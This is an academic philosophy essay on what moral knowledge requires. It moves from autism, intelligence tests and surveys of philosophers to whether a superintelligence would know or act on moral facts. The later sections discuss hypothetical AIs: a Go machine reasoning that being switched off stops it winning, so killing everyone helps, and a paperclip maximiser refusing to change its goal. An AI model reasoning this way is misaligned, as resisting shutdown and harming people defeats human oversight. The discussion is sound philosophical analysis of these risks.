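Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking or intending. Yet autistic children mostly have no trouble with simple moral questions, which suggests that moral knowledge does not depend on this ability from the beginning. Blair gave autistic children the moral/conventional test in 1996 and found that they could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and later studies of children and adults have largely agreed, according to *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*.

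In 2006 Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia added a story about a boy who cries because a girl eats her own biscuit, which he had wanted as well as his. Autistic children did not think the girl had done anything wrong, so they were not simply condemning whatever made someone cry.

Margoni and Surian are more cautious about what autistic children understand. In most of the simple stories, someone means to cause harm and does, so a child could condemn the act because of the harm without thinking about the intention. When harm is accidental, autistic people tend to judge the person who caused it more harshly than non-autistic people do, though not every study has found this.

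That harshness need not reflect a mistake about morality. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because someone else switched the labels, and the patient dies. A colleague who does not realise that the nurse trusted the label may blame her for the death, even if he knows that people deserve less blame for innocent mistakes. He lacks a fact about her state of mind, just as a doctor may fail to guess that a patient wants to telephone her son. So the ability to read other people's minds seems to matter in many moral judgements because it supplies information about the case, and a person who gets this information by asking could do without much of the skill.

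*Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* reports that autistic children reach similar verdicts to neurotypical children but more often justify them by repeating the story or giving a short, concrete reason. This might suggest that they have less moral understanding by Hills's standard, which includes being able to explain why an act is wrong. But they may only find it harder to guess what kind of explanation the experimenter wants.

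The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that empathy is not the basis of morality. Followers of Hume often cite psychopaths, who lack empathy and behave badly, as evidence that it is. Kennett replied that many autistic people also have difficulty with empathy, yet care a great deal about doing what is right. She concluded that moral agents need a concern to act for good reasons, and that they can have this concern without readily sharing other people's feelings.

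One problem with her argument is that "empathy" can mean either working out what someone feels or being moved by it. Autistic people often have trouble working out what others feel, but they may still be moved by suffering they know about. Some researchers attribute autistic people's harsh judgements of accidents to a strong emotional response to the victim. Some autistic adults say they feel more empathy for animals and other autistic adults than for non-autistic people. Autism therefore gives little support to the idea that a mind with no feelings could have moral knowledge.

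Autism counts against the view that moral knowledge requires easily imagining oneself in another person's place, which is how Boyd thinks we usually learn what helps or hurts people. An autistic doctor might not see terror in her patient's face, or guess why the patient is asking about the operation. But she can ask, believe the answer, and know as well as her colleagues do that the patient's fear matters.

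## Evidence from intelligence tests, moral philosophers and surveys

Many people who lack some cognitive ability still recognise ordinary wrongs. Researchers have also studied whether people who reason unusually well make better moral judgements, as they should if reasoning well leads to moral knowledge. These studies looked at gifted teenagers and professional philosophers.

Without an agreed answer key, they rely on substitutes:

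- consistency, or whether a person's judgements fit together
- resistance to irrelevant framing, or whether her answer stays the same when only the wording or order of the questions changes
- agreement with experts
- conduct

Failing one of the first two tests is more informative than passing it, because consistent and steady answers can still be false. Agreement with experts is a good sign only if the experts are reliable, and conduct only if people tend to do what they think is right.

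### The Defining Issues Test

The best-known measure of moral reasoning is the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. People read about dilemmas, such as whether a father should steal food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it, and then rank considerations by importance. According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, people score well if they prioritize ideals and fair procedures, such as protecting basic rights, over personal advantage and existing rules. The main score does not depend on whether they think the father should steal the food.

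Intelligent people do better on the Defining Issues Test. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, reported two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability, who scored higher than their average peers and higher than first-year college students four or five years older. But their advantage seemed to come from their verbal ability, and the researchers found no evidence that the test measures anything else.

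The test's developers disagree. They argued in 1999 that scores predict several things that verbal ability and general intelligence do not fully explain. One review found that scores were significantly related to 37 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and good professional decisions. Another found that discussing moral dilemmas in class raised scores moderately (an effect size of 0.40, against 0.09 in comparison groups).

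Even if Sanders and colleagues are right, the test might still measure something relevant to moral knowledge. Appreciating an argument about rights requires understanding it, which takes verbal skill. The test's developers also included some lofty-sounding but meaningless statements to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive.

The scores are also related to politics, which is more troubling. According to the University of Alabama, their correlations with political attitudes are typically between 0.40 and 0.65, so the two share roughly 16% to 42% of their variation. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues argued that differences in adults' scores mostly reflect political ideology. They found that conservative students could raise their scores by answering as a radical would. These students evidently understood the considerations that earn a high score, but ordinarily thought others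 more important. They may have been wrong, but showing this would require a moral argument.

People with very different moral theories can also score highly. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) say that most modern moral philosophies fit their description of the most advanced kind of thinking, which requires shareable ideals that are open to debate. Moore and Ross would presumably both have done very well. A learned believer who thinks that God's will is not open to scrutiny would do worse, however intelligent she is.

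Studies that use other measures give no clear sign that intelligence improves moral judgement. Among 129 children who heard four stories about wrongdoing, moral development did not correlate significantly with scores on a reasoning test that used figures instead of words. In 2025 Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates reported that British adults with higher cognitive ability tended to endorse moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, less strongly. These adults may have been more alert to exceptions, or they may have cared less. Without an agreed standard for correct moral judgements, it is hard to say whether their judgement was better or worse.

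### Whether philosophers are harder to sway

Rest set the top of the scale using political scientists and philosophers, who had the highest scores. People who study moral questions for a living should be the most likely to have learned to judge them carefully. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' training protects them from irrelevant influences.

In a study published in 2012, more than 300 professional philosophers and larger groups of other academics and non-academics read moral scenarios in different orders. One pair consisted of a dilemma like the one about the footbridge and a dilemma in which someone can save the five people by switching the train to a track where it will kill one person. People who read about pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

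The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that principles will correct biased judgements about cases, since the philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit judgements that the order had already influenced.

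In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers and other academics on a version of a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants must choose between a safe programme and a gamble. Some read that the safe programme will save 200 people, and others that 400 people will die under it. The two descriptions mean the same thing, but in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment 72% chose the safe programme when they read the first and only 22% when they read the second. Philosophers were as susceptible to such effects as other academics, even when they were made to wait and think about other ways of describing the case. Those who said they were experts on the issue, or had already held a stable opinion about it, were no less susceptible.

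Defenders of philosophical expertise reply that these experiments test first reactions to very difficult cases. A philosopher who publishes a view about double effect has usually considered many cases in many orders, and her critics have looked for counterexamples. This is a reasonable defence of the published work, but it is less convincing as a defence of the philosophers themselves, because years of such work should have made their opinions about familiar cases more stable.

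Some evidence suggests that expertise helps a little. In a 2022 article, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. They reported that some of the biases affected even the experts, but the experts had a slight advantage in some cases. They concluded that this was not enough to support the usual defence of expertise.

The experiments show that training in philosophy does not reliably remove one kind of error, but philosophers may still know more about ethics than other people. A philosopher whose judgments about trolley cases can be swayed may still have noticed, for example, that her arguments for equality apply to people she used to ignore.

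### How ethics professors behave

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, giving blood, answering students' emails and donating to charity. For some of these, they could compare the professors' answers with records of their behavior.

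The ethicists held stricter views on some questions but did not clearly behave better on any of them. For example, 60% of the ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, almost exactly the average for all the professors.

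The ethicists were also not consistently better than others at living up to their own views. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) found that, of the groups compared, ethicists showed the strongest link between attitude and behaviour for voting but the weakest for charitable donations.

If knowing what is right made people do it, these results would suggest that ethicists know no more than their colleagues. Defenders can answer that someone may know she should give more to charity but still keep the money. Railton's Knave is an extreme example, and weakness of will is a common one. Some ethicists might also have behaved worse without studying ethics, though a survey taken at one time cannot show this.

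Ethicists' views about eating meat are more relevant to moral knowledge than whether they eat it. Far more ethicists than other professors think it is wrong to eat mammals, and reflection may be the reason. The survey doesn't show whether this view is correct, so reflection may have led many ethicists to a moral truth or into a mistake. The survey also can't rule out that people who worry about animals are more likely to become ethicists.

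### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey shows how far philosophers agree. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and the percentages here combine the two. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung gives the figures for metaethicists, who specialise in questions such as whether there are moral facts.

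| View | All respondents | Metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| Other answers on realism | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| Internalism about moral motivation | 41.0% | 41.2% |
| Externalism about moral motivation | 39.3% | 44.8% |
| Other answers on motivation | 22.0% | 16.7% |

(Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Respondents could give more than one answer, so some columns add up to more than 100%.)

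Most philosophers are moral realists, but specialists are only slightly more likely to be realists than philosophers in general. They are also almost evenly divided about moral motivation. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, nearly 12% of all respondents were undecided. In departments that can be compared over time, support for internalism fell from 34.9% in 2009 to 29.6% in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%. This put externalism ahead, but it does not look much like experts converging on an answer.

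Philosophers disagree even more about what makes acts right. Among all respondents, 37.0% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 32.1% deontology, which gives duties weight apart from their consequences; and 30.6% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some accepted more than one, but if only one of these theories is correct, at least 63% of respondents neither accepted nor leaned towards it.

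Philosophers agree more about some cases. On the two train dilemmas, 63% said that one ought to switch the train and 13% that one ought not to, while 56% opposed pushing the man and 22% supported it.

### The argument from disagreement

Such figures support a simple argument about the skills that moral knowledge requires:

1. Philosophers who are about equally able, informed and practised in moral reasoning give incompatible answers to some moral questions.
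2. If a question has a true answer that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, people who give incompatible answers to it cannot all be right.
3. So some able, informed and practised reasoners do not know the answer.
4. So ability, information and practice, at the level these philosophers have reached, are not enough to guarantee knowledge of it.

Moore and Ross are only two examples of this and might be unusual, but the survey suggests that it happens on a large scale. Even if some respondents were less careful than others, as a realist could argue, it is hard to believe that nearly all the careful ones hold the same theory.

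The argument allows that some of the philosophers know the answer. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth (2019) explains how disagreement can threaten their knowledge too. He thinks disagreement is weak evidence against the existence of moral facts, since people make mistakes about all sorts of facts. The greater threat is that it may show that our ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable.

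Realists usually think that sincere, unbiased people would very probably find the moral truth under favourable conditions. They also think that slavery is wrong, yet whole societies have accepted it, and every society contains sincere moral inquirers. A realist therefore has to explain why the inquirers in those societies failed and why she has succeeded. If she cannot, Smyth argues, her own success begins to look like a coincidence, and she has less reason to trust her moral beliefs.

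Some philosophers deny that she needs such an explanation. They say that if she has good enough reasons to think slavery wrong, she may stay confident even when people who seem equally reliable disagree. This view is appealing when the reason is as obvious as the suffering of slaves, but it would be less so if Moore and Ross each used it to stay confident about promises.

### How realists explain disagreement

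Realists often say that much moral disagreement is about non-moral facts. For example, Ralph Wedgwood points out that Aristotle defended some slavery because he thought non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that it was good for them to be slaves, a belief that modern evidence refutes. Boyd thinks agreement about non-moral facts would remove almost all disagreement about the moral issues that arise in ordinary life. If he is right, learning more about the world would settle most moral disputes, and skills such as prediction would be very valuable.

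Smyth thinks this explanation almost always fails for important disagreements. Some beliefs that seem factual are really moral beliefs. In the twelfth century, the abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be "really human". Peter was addressing Jews, so he can hardly have thought they lacked the intelligence to understand him. He doubted their humanity because they denied that Jesus was the son of God. They did deny it, so his contempt can't be explained by a false belief about what they thought.

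People also give factual reasons that did not produce their opinions. Someone who hates cockroaches may say they spread disease, but would probably go on hating them if you proved that they don't. Smyth thinks support for the death penalty is similar. Supporters often say it deters murder, but if they learned that it doesn't, most would probably still think that the worst murderers deserve to die.

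He offers a rough calculation, inspired by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that intuition produces most moral judgements. He assumes that gut reactions explain 75% of moral beliefs and non-moral beliefs explain the other 25%. For any two conflicting beliefs, the chance that gut reactions explain both is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the chance that non-moral beliefs explain both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The calculation treats the two beliefs as independent, and the 75% is only an illustration. In the remaining 38% of cases, a non-moral belief still explains one side. Facts can also influence gut reactions, as when someone stops being disgusted by a food after learning what is in it.

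Boyd's explanation therefore probably covers more disputes than Smyth allows, but it does not cover the most theoretical ones. Consequentialists and deontologists agree about how many people the train will kill. Ross even stipulated all the effects of keeping the promise, and his answer still differed from the one Moore's theory implies.

Bias is another explanation for moral disagreement. Enoch says that people let their interests influence their beliefs, and that others manipulate them, so it is easy to see why they would disagree even if there were moral facts. Smyth replies that if bias is this common, it probably affects the realist's beliefs too. The realist needs evidence that it affects her opponents more.

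Sometimes a realist has a reason to trust one side of a moral disagreement more than the other. For example, many British abolitionists, unlike slave-owners, had little to gain whether slavery ended or not, which is some reason to trust them more. A similar difference is much harder to find between philosophers who would push the man off the bridge in the trolley problem and those who would not.

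In a further reply, Simon Fitzpatrick suggests that most people absorb their group's norms and seldom examine them, so their disagreements might disappear if they sought reflective equilibrium. Smyth answers that few realists came to oppose slavery this way, and that a conjecture about what reflection would show cannot restore trust in beliefs that seem unreliable. Moreover, philosophers have reflected a great deal and still disagree.

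Realists can also point out that philosophers spend their time on questions that remain open, so a survey of their debates makes morality look more contested than it is. The survey had no question about whether gratuitous cruelty is wrong, presumably because almost everyone would have said yes. Even on abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, which divides the public in many countries, 82% of respondents thought it permissible and 13% did not.

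This is a good reason not to extend the argument from disagreement to all of morality. But agreement is better evidence of knowledge when people reach it independently, and philosophers in 2020 had mostly grown up in societies that condemned slavery. Smyth notes that support for slavery was almost universal before 1700. A survey of educated people in an ancient city might have found that nearly all of them supported it.

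People can also agree about what to do without agreeing about why. Rest and colleagues recount the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's experience on an American commission that drew up rules for research on human subjects. Its 11 members could agree about particular cases, but not about which principles justified their judgements. Ross and Williamson would expect this if people recognise particular wrongs before they know any general principles. We would also expect it if the members had simply had similar upbringings, and both explanations could be partly true.

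## Arguments about whether a superintelligent agent would know moral facts

Able and well-informed philosophers disagree about which moral theory is true, but perhaps no human is intelligent enough to find out. A superintelligence, an artificial agent far more capable than any human in nearly all cognitive tasks, might succeed where they have failed. The argument for thinking so is short:

1. It is possible to know some moral facts.
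2. A superintelligence would excel at knowing whatever it is possible to know.
3. So a superintelligence would know those moral facts.

Most moral realists accept the first premise. The second could be trivial or very controversial, depending on what "superintelligence" means. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, which says that a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans "in virtually all domains of interest". If ethics is one of the domains in which it must excel, a superintelligence has moral insight by definition.

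But a definition does not establish what a particular machine is like. Suppose a company builds a machine that forecasts, proves theorems and designs drugs far better than any human. If it must be shown to have moral insight before it counts as a superintelligence, the argument gives no reason to expect it to qualify. If its skill at those tasks is enough, the argument works only if excellence at them brings excellence at ethics, and that claim needs support. The word "virtually" also leaves room for a machine that exceeds humans at everything except ethics.

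The assumption that a superintelligent agent would know moral facts needs most support if superintelligence means only great instrumental rationality. Many realists think that moral knowledge also requires something else, such as a good upbringing, the experience of pain, or starting values that are roughly right. If so, humans might know a moral fact that a machine without their history could not. Similarly, a patient knows from experience how frightened she is, and her surgeon can't know it that way, however clever he is.

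### The orthogonality thesis

Much of the debate about the morals of intelligent machines starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It seeks metal, electricity and knowledge of chemistry only because they help it make paperclips.

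The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not how likely they are or how easy they would be to build.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Someone might object that great intelligence would bring moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs motivate by themselves. Hume denied that any belief does this, but Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation from its moral beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be possible to build a system so alien that it steers the world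 towards a goal without having anything much like beliefs or desires.

An agent with overriding desires could know every moral truth, whereas the alien system would presumably know none. The orthogonality thesis could be true in either case, so we can't infer from it whether a superintelligence would have moral knowledge.

Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He sets moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about it and he wants to know which motivations people could build into a machine.

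Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that seeks whatever reward its designer specifies. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking it to design an AI that a real computer could run and that would pursue some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no highly intelligent AI could have goal G must say that AIXI would fail at this task, and that a human society would also fail if it spent a million years and huge resources on it. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe. He adds that humans have wanted an enormous variety of things, and that if people can build AI at all, they can probably build it with any goal that some human has had.

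An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, contains an argument about oracles, which are superintelligent machines that accurately answer questions about the world. Someone could connect an oracle to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would generate plans, ask the oracle what each would lead to, and choose the one that would produce the most paperclips. The combined system would pursue paperclips with superhuman foresight. So anyone who thinks that no superintelligent system could have this goal must also think that nobody could build an oracle.

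This argument about goals is persuasive, and it bears on knowledge too. The oracle must be able to predict how many paperclips each plan would produce, but it need not know whether any of the plans is wrong. So it seems that a system could be extremely good at achieving its goals without any moral knowledge. It might still have some, if it also learned some ethics in learning to forecast so well.

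A reader of the draft suggested that intelligence and ethics might go together because a machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that ability might lead every such machine to the same final goal. Armstrong replied that nobody understands philosophy well enough to say that this is likely. That is true, but the draft calls such convergence very unlikely, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that either.

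### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. They set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could bring about the extinction of humanity.

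They think humans would lose control only of a machine with general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. They say the claim that any intelligence can go with any goals is true only of instrumental intelligence, which finds the best way to reach a goal without questioning it. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

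Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear superintelligence expect such a machine to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they do not seem to expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line between what the machine would and would not realise looks arbitrary.

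If prediction and moral thought take different skills, it is not arbitrary to suppose that a machine could be capable of the first but not the second. A machine can predict that it will not win a game if someone turns it off. Moore and Ross did not use prediction to learn whether promises matter, and the machine might not be able to learn it that way either. Still, Müller and Cannon are right that nobody can simply assume such a capable machine would lack moral insight.

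In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. He grants that a superintelligence could consider any claim that humans can, but says it would not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false and an intelligent machine avoids false beliefs. He thinks the Go machine might reject the claim about promises for the same reason. To a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "better" has to do with winning more games, and keeping a promise is not better in that sense.

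A realist should accept the distinction, which is useful because someone can understand a moral claim without believing it, as Moore presumably did with Ross's claim about promises. But a realist should reject this use of it. If realism is true, whether it is better to keep a promise does not depend on what the machine wants, so a machine that took the question to be about Go would have misunderstood it.

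Häggström recognises that he might be assuming that morality is subjective, so he also considers two objective definitions, on which an act has "negative utility" if it breaks the Ten Commandments or if it reduces total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could easily discover that killing everyone would reduce that total, but he thinks it would answer that it cares only about Go.

A machine could give that answer without having moral knowledge. It might know that killing everyone would reduce the total without knowing that reducing the total is wrong, and Häggström's example leaves open whether it could learn that this is wrong.

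### Moral learning as part of general learning

Some philosophers have offered reasons to expect an intelligent agent to be morally competent too. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the ability to respond properly to evidence and the ability to respond properly to what matters morally have a common source. If they do, engineers could not remove the moral ability from a highly intelligent machine without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

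He starts with how infants learn. In their first weeks, they form expectations about which speech sounds will follow which, and they pay more attention when a sound surprises them. Nobody has to teach them grammar explicitly. The people around them are the most important part of their environment, and predicting people requires some idea of what is going on in their minds. By nine months, infants can tell what someone is trying to do, and later they understand that other people may not share their desires or beliefs.

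Railton thinks better prediction makes these models less self-centred. An animal looking for food does better with a map that does not depend on where it is standing. Similarly, an infant learns how people treat one another, not just how they treat the infant, and uses this to decide whom to imitate and learn from. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or does too much harm.

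Machines might learn ethics in the same way. Railton notes that language systems have learned grammar and meaning by predicting large amounts of text, and he asks whether machines could use similar methods to learn what matters morally in human interactions. He does not think this would require human feelings. A machine could recognise that "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" is a better translation of a line of French poetry than "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling nostalgia. He thinks a machine could likewise understand people without sharing their experiences, if it modelled their inner states well and gave their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions.

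Prediction could explain how a machine came to model people's inner states, but not why it would give their goals any weight. A good poker player also has a detailed and accurate picture of what the other players want and believe, and uses it to win their money. Knave, a cheat Railton himself imagined in 1986, seems to have all the social understanding that an infant is still developing.

Railton answers that intelligence is partly a social achievement. People with Machiavellian personalities can do well by exploiting a community that seeks knowledge, but they would be bad at building one. In experiments that test trust, they are more likely to choose the strategy that economists call rational. No known human community consists mostly of people who choose that strategy, and the communities best at expanding their abilities are the furthest from having such a majority. Railton also argues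 that self-driving cars that share their data will learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that withhold it for strategic advantage.

This is a good reason to expect fairness and trust to help agents who have different goals and need each other, but it is less clear that it would apply to a superintelligence. A thousand copies of a paperclip-making machine could share everything they learned because they all had the same goal. Human communities have also often built up a great deal of knowledge and been fair to their own members while keeping slaves.

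Railton also cites evidence that psychopaths have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing what will happen to them. This fits his view, but it concerns human brains, where the same injury or developmental problem can affect several abilities at once. Psychopaths also recognise ordinary wrongs better than people used to think. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a machine with good foresight to be good at ethics.

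### Learning what to want

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, bases his argument on the practical difficulty of giving a machine any complicated goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague. The machine would need to know whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether something is still a paperclip if there is no paper left to clip. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

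But it is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal. If it changes its goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning how well all the machine's goals and beliefs fit together. Coherence is definite enough to guide the machine but too abstract to be a goal itself.

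He then tries to get from coherence to ethics in several steps:

1. To carry out a long plan, the machine must cooperate with its own later selves.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. What connects the machine to both is a shared goal.
3. The same connection runs backwards to the people who designed the machine. It has to consult their goals to find out what its own goal is, and it can then work out that they wanted paperclips that hold paper together.
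4. Its designers' goals are connected to other people's in turn, again without sharp lines.
5. So the machine will look for coherence among everyone's goals, and doing this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The fourth step is meant to deal with a designer who is a mad scientist and wants revenge on her first boss. The machine would recognize that her goals also grew out of other people's goals, and would not limit itself to hers.

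Petersen thinks coherence would rule out some strange goals that Bostrom considers compatible with great intelligence, such as Parfit's example of indifference to future pain on Tuesdays. He borrows Sharon Street's character Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday, without proper anaesthetic, because it is slightly cheaper. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. She is planning badly, because her plan conflicts with what she knows she will want on Tuesday. But Petersen does not claim that coherence alone makes an agent good. He mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

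This is a good point about Hortense, who wants different things on different days, but a machine that always wanted paperclips would have no such conflict.

The argument seems weakest where the machine goes from consulting its designers' goals to adopting them. An interpreter has to know what a speaker wants to translate a vague request, but she doesn't have to want it herself. Similarly, the machine might need to know why people wanted paperclips to decide whether staples count, yet keep making paperclips after everyone was dead. The lack of a sharp line between two people also doesn't imply that their goals matter equally. The machine would need some further reason to be impartial, which prediction also failed to supply.

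Petersen admits that his argument does not cover a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible with an exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. This rough personal estimate is fair for an argument with so many steps, each of which he considers plausible.

### Whether philosophical ability would come by default

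The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, which gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could, at least in principle, build AIs that get important moral questions right. Whether most superintelligences would discover the right answers is a different question, and the estimate is compatible with thinking they would not. The essay also claims that AIs are likely to get closer to the right answers than humans, even if they don't reach them.

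One reason to think a superintelligent agent would know moral facts is that humans already know things they cannot check. For example, we know that stars go on existing after they move too far away for anyone ever to see them, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago. Like de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Bentham's Bulldog thinks that philosophical ability was a by-product of evolution, and he reasons that people who set out to build clear thinkers should be able to do better than evolution did.

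The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent agent would have philosophical ability by default. It might, if the habits of mind that make an agent accurate about other subjects also make it accurate about ethics. But if reasoning only makes an agent's beliefs more consistent, an agent that starts with mistaken moral beliefs could keep them, as Rosie keeps her mistaken beliefs about helium.

Bentham's Bulldog therefore describes some ways people could deliberately try to produce philosophical ability. In one, human philosophers would grade AIs, the best of those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy usually being easier to recognise than to write. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

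Carl Shulman suggests another plan, in which people would train several superintelligences to form beliefs in different ways. One might put a lot of weight on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. The one that did best on questions whose answers people can check, in mathematics, science and forecasting, would then answer the moral questions.

Neither plan clearly helps resolve a dispute like the one between Moore and Ross. A good grader might give both full marks. Shulman's tests might not distinguish their views either, because two machines could make identical forecasts but give different answers about whether promises matter apart from their effects. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges both kinds of problem and suggests trusting AIs most where different models or methods lead to the same answer. That is sensible, but the agreement would be weaker evidence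 if all the AIs had learned from the same human writing.

The essay also considers whether an AI that could not feel pleasure or pain might be unable to recognize that pleasure is good and pain is bad. It replies that AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. It adds that if some moral knowledge requires consciousness, people could build conscious AIs and leave the moral reflection to them.

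On the first reply, an unconscious machine would have only second-hand knowledge of pain, like a blind person's knowledge of colours. The second reply assumes that machines can be conscious and that we could tell which ones were. It also implies that intelligence alone might not be enough, since the conscious machine would know something that an equally intelligent unconscious one did not.

### From moral knowledge to moral motivation

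Suppose that a superintelligence would know the moral facts after all. Whether it would act on them is a separate question, but one argument runs the two together. Dung finds it in a 2018 paper by Häggström, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. There are moral facts, as moral realists say.
2. It is possible to know these facts, as moral sceptics deny, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, as moral internalists say.
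4. So a superintelligence would necessarily be motivated to act morally.

The argument has a gap that has been present since this debate began. A person who rejects scepticism thinks that someone can know moral facts, but need not think that every sufficiently intelligent agent can. Häggström saw that more was necessary, and in 2021 he used the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for three claims combined: that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and that any such agent who knew it would act on it. He is sceptical that all three are true.

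His argument also needs a much stronger form of internalism than most internalists would accept. Many of them think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other desires can outweigh this motivation. So a machine might judge that turning people into paperclips is wrong, be slightly reluctant to do it, and still do it.

Dung replies that the argument fails even if the strong version of internalism is true. Internalists make a claim about which thoughts count as moral judgements, not a prediction that moral thoughts will cause good behaviour. They usually accept that there could be amoralists, people who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but are completely unmoved by it. They deny only that these people sincerely judge that they ought to do anything. Perhaps an amoralist uses "wrong" only to mean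 what other people call wrong.

Internalism also allows that someone could build a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

His reply seems right. If knowing that killing is wrong involves sincerely judging that it is, then the strong version of internalism implies that this machine does not know that killing is wrong. An internalist who thinks such a machine is possible must therefore deny that superintelligence guarantees moral knowledge. Someone who rejects internalism can say that the machine knows killing is wrong but does not care, and could still agree with the internalist about everything the machine would ever say or do.

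Häggström explains why a machine that knew the moral facts might still keep its bad goals, even though a realist might hope it would give them up. Suppose a paperclip machine considers whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. Since it wants paperclips, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and in almost every case it will keep its original goal. Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you stopped wanting that, it would be bad for the goal, since you might join the other side.

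There are odd exceptions in which the paperclip machine would change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems and can read the paperclip machine's mind. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip machine would then adopt the new goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

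This account of how machines choose assumes that only an agent's existing goals can motivate it. Anyone who thinks that moral knowledge motivates by itself will reject that assumption, and Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular here. People also seem to change what they fundamentally want, but Dung suggests that their most basic drives, such as the drive to breathe, don't change, and that a machine's final goal might be like those drives.

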